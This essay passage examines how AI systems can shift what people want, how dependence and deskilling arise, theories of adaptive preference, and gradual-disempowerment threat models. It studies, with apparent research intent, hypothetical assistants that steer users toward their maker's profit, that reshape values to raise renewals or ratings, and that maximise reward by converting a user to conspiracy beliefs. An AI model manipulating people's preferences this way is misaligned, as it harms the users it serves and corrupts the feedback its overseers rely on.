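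Other experiments show that a short conversation with an AI can change people's views. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also describes a study in which people adopted moral advice much less often when the AI justified it badly, so they weren't simply obeying.

Talking to an AI can shift people's political views for weeks. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models, many of which the researchers had instructed to persuade them. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, about two-fifths of the immediate effect remained. Lasting effects can also be welcome. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy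 theory they held by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

The AI's influence in these experiments didn't require dependence. Most participants had only just started using it, and it influenced them by offering facts and arguments. Its influence could grow if people who rely on an AI every day hear its arguments more often and other people's less often, but these experiments didn't test that.

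### Skill and work

People who let an AI system do part of their work may become worse at doing it themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients in the months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22% in the months after.

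The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the researchers didn't randomize the doctors' exposure to AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

Beginners who rely on AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish secondary-school pupils a chatbot for practising mathematics. These pupils solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that both groups took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, though those who asked it for explanations tended to do better than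 those who just had it write the code.

These studies show reliance in a strict sense, because people performed worse once the AI was gone. They don't show that anyone's values changed, since a doctor can get worse at finding growths and still want to find them.

Losing skills might indirectly affect whether people accept an AI system. A doctor who can no longer work well without a system has more to lose by complaining about it, and may be less able to notice its mistakes. A firm can become dependent even if its employees lose no skills. If it stops hiring junior programmers because AI does the work they used to learn from, it may have nobody to take over when its senior programmers retire.

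Some people who use AI at work don't depend on it much. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks spent about as long working as those who didn't. The researchers didn't report how much work people completed, so those who gave up AI may have got less done in that time.

### The comparison with other tools and experts

Most reliance is harmless. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill takes power away from people only if they need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. Their example is navigating by the stars, which few people can now do. Hardly anyone minds, because satellite navigation gets them where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues also point out that children reasonably defer to parents, and patients to doctors.

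The comparison with doctors is more useful, because a doctor can influence what people want as well as what they can do. A patient may depend on a surgeon for her life and still think he is arrogant, ignore his views on politics and refuse an operation. Several findings on AI fit this pattern. Many people stopped using chatbots within a year, participants rejected badly argued moral advice, and GPT-4o's users opposed the company they depended on. On this view, relying on AI mostly leaves people's wants unchanged and helps them get more of what they want.

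Medicine has protections that most AI advice lacks. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors receive substantial ethical training because their position gives them so much influence over patients. Doctors can also lose the right to practise, and patients can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere. A person who asks two chatbots may get the same mistake twice if both learned it from similar text. Doctors also mostly advise on health, while a single chatbot may advise the same person on their health, marriage, job and vote.

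Navigation is an even weaker comparison. People choose the destination before they ask for the route, and they can see whether they have arrived. Someone who asks an AI whether to leave their husband is partly asking what goal to pursue, and may never find out whether the advice was good. So the comparison with harmless tools works well for coding and recipes, but much less well for the personal subjects in which Sharma and colleagues found the most risk.

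### How to test for acceptance

To test whether dependence makes people accept a goal they had rejected, researchers would need to start with people who reject it. Suppose an AI assistant manages people's household bills, and whenever two suppliers offer the same price, it picks the one that pays the assistant's maker. Researchers could ask a large group what they think of this practice and several others, then recruit those who object to this one.

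All participants would use the assistant for six months, knowing about the practice. For half of them, chosen at random, it would be the only convenient way to manage their bills. The others would use it just as much but have an equally good alternative ready. This would separate the effects of dependence from those of use and gratitude, since both groups would get the same help.

The researchers would then ask everyone privately whether the practice was acceptable. Because people may say what they think is expected, the researchers should also offer a real choice, such as paying £5 to turn the practice off. Finally, they would give the dependent group the alternative too, and ask again a month later.

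If more of the dependent group had dropped their objection, and many of them objected again once they had an alternative, dependence would be the likely cause. If they went on accepting the practice, they might have changed their minds for good, and researchers could interview them to find out why. If a large enough study found no difference between the groups, that would be evidence against the claim. For example, if 10% of people with an alternative and 20% of those without one dropped their objection, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

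Such an experiment could test only small goals, because it would be unethical to make people depend on an AI system pursuing something they found appalling. People might easily give up an objection to a supplier's commission and still refuse to accept anything worse. To study more serious goals, researchers would have to follow people who come to depend on AI in ordinary life, and record their objections before they become dependent.

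## Telling considered acceptance from adaptation to circumstances

Someone who objects to an assistant's practice in January and accepts it in June may have learned something, or may just have got used to it. An experiment could show that dependence caused the change without showing which of these happened. The difference matters because people can get used to very bad things, so getting used to a practice is little evidence that it is good.

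### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them, so its lack of interest can't justify keeping them from it. If we judged an arrangement by how far it gives people what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox would count as harmless, and a ruler could justify almost any restriction by waiting for people to stop minding it.

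Elster doesn't object to people deliberately fitting their wants to their circumstances, which he calls "character planning". A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and teach herself to love it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, collects the ways Elster distinguishes her from the fox. She changes her preferences consciously, guided by a preference about what to prefer, and comes to think more of what she can have. The fox's preferences are changed by a drive, without its awareness. It comes to think less of what it can't have, and tends to go further than it needs to.

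Colburn thinks these conditions draw the line in the wrong place. We form most of our preferences unconsciously, including ordinary desires for food and sleep, and there is nothing wrong with them. Preferences about preferences can also be part of the problem. In an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife wants all her desires to be obedient, so she unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes.

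Colburn himself argues that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person *necessarily* doesn't know. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if it realised that it thought so only because they were out of reach. The runner's preference for swimming isn't adaptive on this account, because she knows why she swims and still wants to.

A preference can pass this test and still be bad. In *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986), autonomy depends on how someone came to have a preference, not on what it is for. Conformity can give people admirable desires, and Elster can't rule out fully autonomous spite. He also counts wanting something because it is forbidden, the opposite of sour grapes, as a failure of autonomy. Rejecting an agent's goals can therefore be as unthinking as accepting them, as with a teenager who hates every book the school recommends.

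### Contentment with very little

The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who have adapted to severe deprivation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still be very happy after learning to take pleasure in "small mercies". Sen concluded that happiness is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

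The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband abused her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Vasanti thought the abuse was "painful and bad", but also something women had to put up with. Unlike the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, which changed its opinion of the grapes, Vasanti still thought the abuse was bad but accepted it because she didn't expect anything better. Asking her in a survey only whether she accepted her marriage would not have revealed her opinion of the abuse or why she accepted it.

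### Bargaining within limits

Calling someone's preference adaptive can be a polite way to ignore their judgment. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that when oppressed people seem mistaken about what would improve their lives, they are often judging correctly what they would lose from a change.

Khader takes one example from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who wrote about the Pirzadi women of a Sufi community in India. They live largely in seclusion and veil in public. They say this limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them. Their income depends partly on a shrine, which attracts visitors partly because the women are seen as pure. A reformer who closed the shrine to free them might leave them poorer.

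Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* summarises three mistakes that Khader, in an earlier book, says outsiders make. Outsiders assume that people who make the best of a bad situation actually prefer it. They mistake a forced trade-off for a lack of self-respect, for example when a woman risks catching HIV from her husband because she could lose his income and her safety if she refused sex. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Outsiders seem ready to make such judgements. *Adaptive Preferences*, which surveyed ordinary people about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her.

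Khader keeps the concept but changes the definition. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person might well give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The person needn't be irrational or unaware of anything, so the definition avoids insulting people, but it requires some agreement about what flourishing is. Khader thinks a vague idea of flourishing is enough to start with, and that outsiders should work out the details with the people they want to help. The reviewer asks why we should call a preference adaptive at all if the person has made a reasonable choice in bad conditions.

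Much of this dispute disappears if we separate respecting people's acceptance from treating it as evidence. The Pirzadi women's acceptance of veiling is a strong reason not to ban it, because they know better than outsiders what they would lose under a ban. But it is weak evidence that the arrangement is good, since they would have much the same reasons to accept it if it were unjust. Similarly, a company shouldn't take away an AI assistant that someone relies on merely because they may have come to like it by adapting to their circumstances, but it also shouldn't cite their liking as proof that the assistant has good goals.

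### Four tests

Nobody has found a single question that separates considered acceptance from adaptation. Four questions help, though each has a weakness.

One test of considered acceptance is whether the person would still accept the goal if other options opened up. If miners stop defending the company as soon as another employer arrives, they probably weren't defending it on its merits. But habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, so someone released after thirty years in prison may miss it. New options can also tempt people away from things they rightly value. A marriage can be good even if one partner might leave it for someone rich and famous.

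One test is whether people know what they gave up. A person who has never read a free newspaper can't properly compare it with a censored one. However, we can't fully know some things, such as having children, without living them, and nobody has time to try every kind of life. Knowledge doesn't prevent self-deception either. Aesop's fox presumably knew what grapes taste like, but he still decided that the ones he couldn't reach were sour.

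One test is whether the agent caused the change in the person's preferences and benefited from it. If so, the person's approval is no longer an independent check on the agent. But this is also true of a good piano teacher, who makes pupils love music and earns more when they stay. The test also misses adaptation that nobody planned. No one persuaded the fox in the fable that the grapes were sour, and an agent can benefit from people's resignation without encouraging it.

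*Would their earlier self approve of how the change happened?* This test is about the process, not the result. You might be dismayed to learn that in five years you will support a party you now dislike, but less so if you also learned that you would change your mind after reading its critics and its defenders. You would probably object if the cause were a year of flattery. The weakness is that the earlier self may have bad judgement. They might disapprove of being persuaded by anyone they despise, or approve of believing whatever a guru tells them.

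### Four cases

We can try the tests on four people. A convert left atheism for Catholicism after two years of arguing with a priest. A student grew up despising Roma people and stopped after taking a history course and sharing a flat with a Roma classmate. A contented subject has spent her whole life under a dictator who controls the schools and the news. A user asked an AI assistant to organise his week. The assistant ranks finished tasks above everything else, and a year later he too thinks long lunches with friends are a waste of time.

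| Person | Would still accept with other options? | Knows what they gave up? | Did the agent cause it and gain? | Would their earlier self approve of how it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | Yes, she is free to leave | Yes, she lived as an atheist | Partly, as the church gained a member | Probably |
| Student | Yes | Yes | The university helped cause it but gained little | Perhaps not |
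| Contented subject | Nobody can tell | No | Yes | She has no earlier self with other views |
| User | Unclear | Perhaps not, if the change was gradual | Probably, if busy users pay for longer | It depends on what the assistant did |

The convert does well on nearly every test, so we should take her acceptance seriously. This doesn't show that Catholicism is true, because a Catholic who became an atheist after two years of reading might do just as well. Considered acceptance is better evidence than adaptation, but it can still support opposite conclusions.

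The student may fail the fourth test, since his earlier self might have called the history course brainwashing. Yet his change is plainly an improvement, because he learned that much of what he had believed about Roma people was false, and he can explain why he changed his mind and still doesn't want to change it back. So an earlier self's objection can't be decisive.

The subject's contentment is almost no evidence for or against the dictator. She may be content because the streets are safe and her children are healthy, but we can check those things directly. Her approval of the dictator would be stronger evidence if it lasted for several years after censorship ended.

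The user's case depends on how the assistant influenced him, which he may not have noticed. Experiments have found that conversations with an AI can change people's views for weeks. His earlier self might have no complaint if the assistant openly argued that he was neglecting his work and he came to agree. He would probably have objected if it kept filling his free afternoons because customers who finished more tasks were more likely to renew their subscriptions. The company's training records could show which behaviour was rewarded, whereas a dictator's subjects rarely get to see the plans for their indoctrination.

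It also matters who applies the tests. A dictator could use them to dismiss dissidents by claiming that foreign broadcasters changed their minds and profited from it. Elster considers the objection that power-seekers would misuse any institution for removing bad preferences. He is drawn to public discussion as an alternative, because people arguing in public must appeal to the common good and may gradually come to care about it. But he admits that privileged people are more likely to have the time and confidence to take part. He also notes that people may come to believe what they say in public only to reduce discomfort, which is also why the fox came to think the grapes were sour.

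### When a system can change what people want

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a score that represents what people want, and assume that people will go on wanting the same things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world, and a person may give the same action a high score in one state and a low score in another. So "satisfy the user's preferences" has no single meaning until someone decides which state's scores to use.

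Let *a*ₜ be the system's action at step *t*, and let *R*(*a*, *θ*) be the score that a person in state *θ* gives to action *a*. The person starts in state *θ*₀, is in state *θ*ₜ at step *t*, and ends in state *θ*ₙ after *n* steps. There are then at least three ways to add up the scores:

- by initial preferences, the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*₀)
- by final preferences, the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₙ)
- moment by moment, the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ).

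In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and scores being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Compare a system that never shows him any with one that always does. The first gets 0 by every method, because Bob never changes. The second gets these scores:

| Steps | By initial preferences | By final preferences | Moment by moment |
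|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | −200 | +200 | 0 |
| 3 | −300 | +300 | +100 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

Bob's initial preferences always favour leaving him alone, and his final preferences always favour converting him. Scoring each moment by the preferences he holds at that moment favours leaving him alone if the system plans only one step ahead, and converting him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

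More generally, suppose changing someone lowers their score by *c* points at the first step and raises it by *g* points at every later one. Over *n* steps, the change raises the total score if (*n* − 1)*g* is greater than *c*. Even if *c* is 10,000 and *g* is only 1, the total is higher after 10,002 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting with two states, where the change can't be reversed. If a person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

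Making the system plan less far ahead isn't a reliable solution. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses people's trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will use it, even where one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues say that recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble moment-by-moment scoring, because each click reflects what someone wants at the time. They say that ordinary training on human ratings resembles scoring by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

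### Why initial preferences aren't a safe choice

Relying on initial preferences can trap people, even though Bob's case seems to favor it. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to revive his interest if he later lost it.

Scoring by someone's initial preferences can even lead a system to push them away from those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that scores by his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he is.

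Bob's numbers would also fit the prejudiced student. Suppose he scores his first dinner with a Roma classmate at −100, and the dinner changes him so that he scores each later one at +100. The table would be the same, but most of us would now side with his final preferences. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The scores omit what the four tests cover, such as whether the person learned something true and who gained from the change.

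### Other ways to score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. One method uses the preferences a person would have had without the system. This avoids trapping people in their present views, but it doesn't reward the system for helping them reach better ones, which is much of the point of a tutor or therapist. Another method treats one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have if they were wiser, but someone then has to decide what "wiser" means.

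The most cautious method lets a system act only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, because his initial self can veto the conspiracy theories, but it also lets the student's prejudiced self veto the dinners.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score changes in their own preferences, as well as actions, may help. Bob could then say how bad he thinks it would be to become a conspiracy theorist, separately from how much he dislikes the videos. This would add something like the fourth test to the model, but it would also add that test's weakness, because the student might have given a low score to losing his prejudice.

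More recent work tries to replace expressed preferences as the target instead of choosing between Bobs. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system helps create the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Judging systems only by expressed preferences can't distinguish those that respect people's agency from those that succeed by shaping what people want. We would also have to look at how the preferences changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick" models of value for both AI systems and institutions, roughly meaning models that represent what people care about and not only which option they pick.

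A thick model might help with Bob. He probably cares about having true beliefs both before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, so a system could appeal to that concern instead of choosing between his two opinions of the videos. It would help less with the user who has lost interest in long lunches, because what he cares about may have changed.

Even a clear instruction given in advance may not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Her new request is good evidence of what is best for her if her health has recovered and her doctor has told her to relax, but poor evidence if the assistant has spent months soothing her worries because soothed users gave it higher ratings. She may be entitled to the fast food in either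 case, but the company that makes the assistant should count her satisfaction as a success only in the first.

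## What acceptance does to the prospects of resistance

People must be both willing and able to resist a powerful agent. Acceptance removes their willingness, because people who no longer mind what an agent does rarely try to stop it. If they also depend on the agent, they are less able to resist because it is harder to do without. For example, residents who hate their city's only water company still need its water.

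Losing the ability to resist is usually harder to reverse than losing the will. People who approve of an agent may later change their minds, and little is lost if they can still act. But a firm that has dismissed its bookkeepers can't immediately go back to doing its own accounts if it falls out with its software supplier. Dependence could also weaken the will to resist, if people come to like an agent they can't escape.

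### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Psychologists have two contradictory accounts of how people respond when someone restricts their freedom: *rationalization*, in which they find reasons to like the restriction, and *reactance*, in which they want the forbidden thing more. In an early experiment on reactance, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

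In their first study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing else. Others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and would definitely do so. The rest read that the limits would be lowered if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than those who had read only about safety, and students who thought it uncertain liked it less. Both effects came from people who drove often and were absent in those who rarely drove, who had little to lose.

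The students might have inferred that a law nobody opposed must be a good one. To test this, the second study asked 258 American adults to read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The ban was certain, very likely, somewhat likely or not mentioned. If people were making this inference, both groups should have reacted the same way, because a certain ban in India is as good evidence for such bans as a certain American one. Instead, people who expected a certain ban in their own country said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than people reading about India did, and those who expected a likely ban said that it mattered more. "Very likely" and "somewhat likely" had about the same effect, so even a small chance of avoiding a ban may be enough to make people want to resist it.

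Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that fighting something you can't change is pointless, but wanting an outcome more can motivate you if you have a chance of winning.

Both studies were small, with about 25 students in each group of the first and 32 adults in each group of the second. Some results in the first were borderline. If certainty had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still turn up about 4% of the time, compared with 6% for uncertainty. The overall pattern in the second study was much less likely to have arisen by chance. But participants were only reading about a law on a screen, and Laurin and colleagues acknowledge that some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, such as a law requiring the state to arrange all marriages.

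Reactance may also require attention to the restriction, as well as uncertainty. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which people turned against a policy only when the researchers got them to focus fully on how it restricted them. When they were distracted, or nobody pointed out the restriction, they tended to favour the policy. If reactance does require this attention, an AI system that quietly removes an option in an update may meet little opposition, even if users could easily have kept the option.

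### After a change takes effect

Laurin later studied real changes. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports that San Francisco residents surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favorably than those surveyed just before. In Ontario, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, including parks and restaurant patios, where smoking was about to be banned. Those asked again before the ban gave similar answers, but those asked again after it began remembered having smoked less in the places where smoking was now illegal.

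Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once it began, even among those who had wanted someone else to win. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, this happened whether or not people had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of him. Everyone had known for weeks that he would take office, so certainty alone can't explain the change. Laurin suggests that an event feels more real once it happens. In the Association's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she concludes that polls taken before a new policy overestimate how much opposition it will meet.

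Greater acceptance does not necessarily make resistance less likely. Someone's opinion of a president can rise from terrible to very bad without making them any less willing to protest. Millions of people marched against Trump the day after his inauguration.

No direct replication of the 2012 experiments seems to have appeared. *Turning Restriction Into Change* describes a related test in which about 110 people read about a voluntary or mandatory environmental scheme. Neither of two mandatory versions produced significantly more reactance than the voluntary one. Cognitive dissonance theory also predicts that people rationalize, but in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss a large multi-laboratory study that failed to reproduce one of the field's standard results. They stress that they tested only one kind of experiment. It is reasonable to believe that people often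 come to see what they cannot change slightly more favorably, but there is little evidence about how far this goes when the stakes are high.

### Believing that AI is inevitable

If certainty makes people like a restriction more, then convincing them that AI will inevitably take over most decisions could make them accept the takeover, even if it isn't inevitable. Their acceptance could then make the prediction come true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the same process in banking, where a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

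Some people who build AI think this way. In June 2026 the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has talked at length off the record with researchers at the leading AI companies. Sun found that one of their motives was a belief that technology will advance whatever anyone does. She also thought people in China were adopting AI less out of optimism than because they expected it to come anyway.

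Opponents could also use Laurin's results by trying to show that the outcome is still open. Laurin and colleagues speculate that this happened in the Arab uprisings of 2011. After Tunisia's president fled, people in neighbouring countries saw that such rulers could fall, and may have stopped rationalizing their own rulers.

Europeans' views on AI and jobs suggest that pessimism can lead to resignation without approval. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* uses surveys of 37,097 people in 38 countries. In most of them, the prevailing view is that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and the study concludes that this belief makes people less politically engaged. Armin Granulo, one of the researchers, told ScienceBlog that people's beliefs could change if they heard that democratic choices can shape AI's path. Someone who expects to lose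 their job and thinks politicians can't help may stop voting without liking AI any better.

Warnings alone don't seem to move people much. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) describes a study in which participants read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates worried them slightly more but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that politicising AI makes it less likely to mobilise people.

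### Hidden dissent

The economist Timur Kuran explains sudden uprisings differently. He argues that people living under a feared government often pretend to support it. Each sees the others' pretended support and concludes that opponents are rare. When a few people protest safely, others realise that they aren't alone, and a government that looked secure can collapse in weeks. Soon after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

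Laurin's explanation and Kuran's both predict that opposition will surge when a ruler looks weak. Laurin's implies that many people had persuaded themselves beforehand that the ruler was tolerable, while Kuran's implies that they had hated him all along. Only private answers collected before the uprising could distinguish the two, but people in a dictatorship have good reason not to answer a pollster honestly.

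The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a few people. Suppose ten workers are deciding whether to strike. One will strike whatever the others do, one will join if one other person has, one if two others have, and so on, up to a worker who will join only if all nine others have. The first worker strikes, which brings in the next, and soon all ten are on strike. But if the worker who needed one other person needs two instead, the first worker strikes and nobody follows.

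The average number of others a worker needs has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of the workers' attitudes would hardly have shown the change. We can use the same ten workers to see how acceptance and dependence could affect resistance.

| Change among the ten workers | Number who strike |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The worker who needed nine others comes to accept the employer | 9 |
| The worker who needed three others comes to accept the employer | 3 |
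| Everyone depends more on the job, and needs one more person to go first | 0 |

One worker's acceptance can have very little effect or stop a strike, depending on which worker it is. A slight increase in everyone's dependence can prevent a strike even though all ten workers dislike the employer as much as before. Real groups are less fragile than this one because workers talk to each other, try again after failing and can promise to act together, which is much of what a trade union is for.

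Opposition to AI is mostly open in countries where people can answer polls freely, but it may be more hidden inside AI companies. Sun says that "doomer", a word for people who fear disaster from AI, is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, so some researchers may keep their worries to themselves and overestimate their colleagues' confidence.

### Obedience that hides resistance

The political scientist James Scott thought that scholars who looked for strikes and revolutions missed most resistance. In the late 1970s he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters were replacing poor labourers. The labourers were polite to the landowners in public but mocked them in private, and some worked slowly, stole grain or damaged machines.

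People who seem to accept AI may behave similarly. An employee whose manager insists on AI may run the program, ignore its answer and do the work by hand. Jedlička also mentions people who try to sabotage AI systems by spoiling the data that developers train them on. So widespread use of an AI system doesn't show that its users accept its goals, or even that they follow its instructions.

Quiet resistance can make an unpopular policy expensive, but it rarely removes whoever is responsible. It also works best where nobody is watching closely, and AI could let employers and governments watch much more closely than a Malaysian landowner could. Some women in the village resisted more boldly by showing reluctance to plant rice for farmers who had hired combine harvesters, but they gave in when the farmers threatened to replace them with workers from elsewhere.

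### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that AI could become a substitute for nearly everyone. Their argument doesn't need an AI system that seizes power, or even one that disobeys. It has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
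3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may be better than people at earning the rewards.
5. A failure in one system can spread to the others, as when a company uses its profits to influence the law.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose control of resources and decisions, and might not survive.

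Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies practised slavery and genocide even while they relied on people. They defend the first claim by arguing that this reliance still set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. A society run by AI might survive without meeting those needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. One worry about dictators is that, with obedient AI systems, they wouldn't need other people's cooperation. These claims extend that worry to elected governments. If AI systems generated the tax revenue, staffed government offices and fought the wars, citizens could keep the vote and still lose much of what makes governments listen to them.

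States funded by oil give some idea of what could follow, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, claims that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is overstated, since Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on their citizens' schools, hospitals and public jobs. These states may instead show that people with little leverage can be comfortable for as long as their rulers choose. Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil income, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its example supports the paper's advice to tax the text that AI systems process, and to start before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

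The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* grants that people will stop earning wages but finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. People could live on shares in AI companies, for example, or on payments from a government that taxed those companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich while losing control over where the economy goes. They add that if everyone lived on government payments, the state would have much more power over its citizens, who would have less power over it.

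Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. The argument includes many ways for a loss of influence to lead to further loss, but few for it to provoke a reaction. Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who lose their jobs or independence to organise against them. Countries would probably also take different paths. The European Union's regulations might soften the shock, and China's Communist Party might tightly control how the country uses AI.

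Jedlička's historical examples show that people may resist a technology that threatens their living, but they offer limited comfort because the revolts didn't stop the technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. The government also needed human soldiers to defeat the Luddites. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could predict unrest and shut it down early, without needing soldiers who might change sides.

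*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that dependence needn't lead to disempowerment. It defines a loss of influence as permanent only if people lose every realistic way of getting it back. A country whose hospitals couldn't run without AI would be very dependent, but it would not be permanently disempowered if its parliament could still order a different system and wait two years for it.

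The process could also start while people still seem to be in charge. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. Suppose some newspaper editors let an AI choose the stories, and their papers can then publish twice as much and drive out the rest. A human editor would still approve every page, but the news would increasingly reflect the AI's choices.

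The argument for gradual disempowerment plausibly explains how people could lose the ability to resist even if most of them never accepted what was happening. It doesn't establish how likely this is, which depends largely on whether people act while others still need their work.

### When the agent needs people

People who depend on an agent still have some power over it if it also needs them. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, when studios still needed human writers, and won limits on how the studios could use AI. Sun points out that many factories had strong unions when they automated in the twentieth century, so workers could bargain for safer jobs and a share of the gains. Most office workers now have no such union.

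Some optimists compare our future position to that of bees. We could wipe out bees if we tried hard enough, but we have good reason to protect them because they pollinate our crops. Similarly, a powerful AI system whose goals differed from ours might look after us because we were useful to it.

The comparison with bees is a fair reply to the claim that a powerful agent with different goals must destroy us, but it gives much less reason to hope that we would keep control. Bees can't withhold pollination to get better terms, and beekeepers decide where the bees live and how much of their honey to take. Being useful protects bees only while nothing cheaper does the job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work.

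AI systems still need people far more than farmers need bees. People build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres that these systems depend on, and they can refuse to. But refusing gives people leverage only if they can act together. If one town turns away a data centre and the next welcomes it, the company loses little more than time.

### Public opposition in 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them dislike where it is going. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that in October 64% thought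 AI was developing too fast.

Besides voicing opposition in polls, people have protested against data centres, gone on hunger strike and booed at graduation ceremonies, and technology leaders have themselves called for a slowdown. In November, according to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies to block the development of more advanced models. A few people have turned to violence. Someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Sun thinks that data-centre protests may not be the best way to make AI safer but that people see few other ways to influence it.

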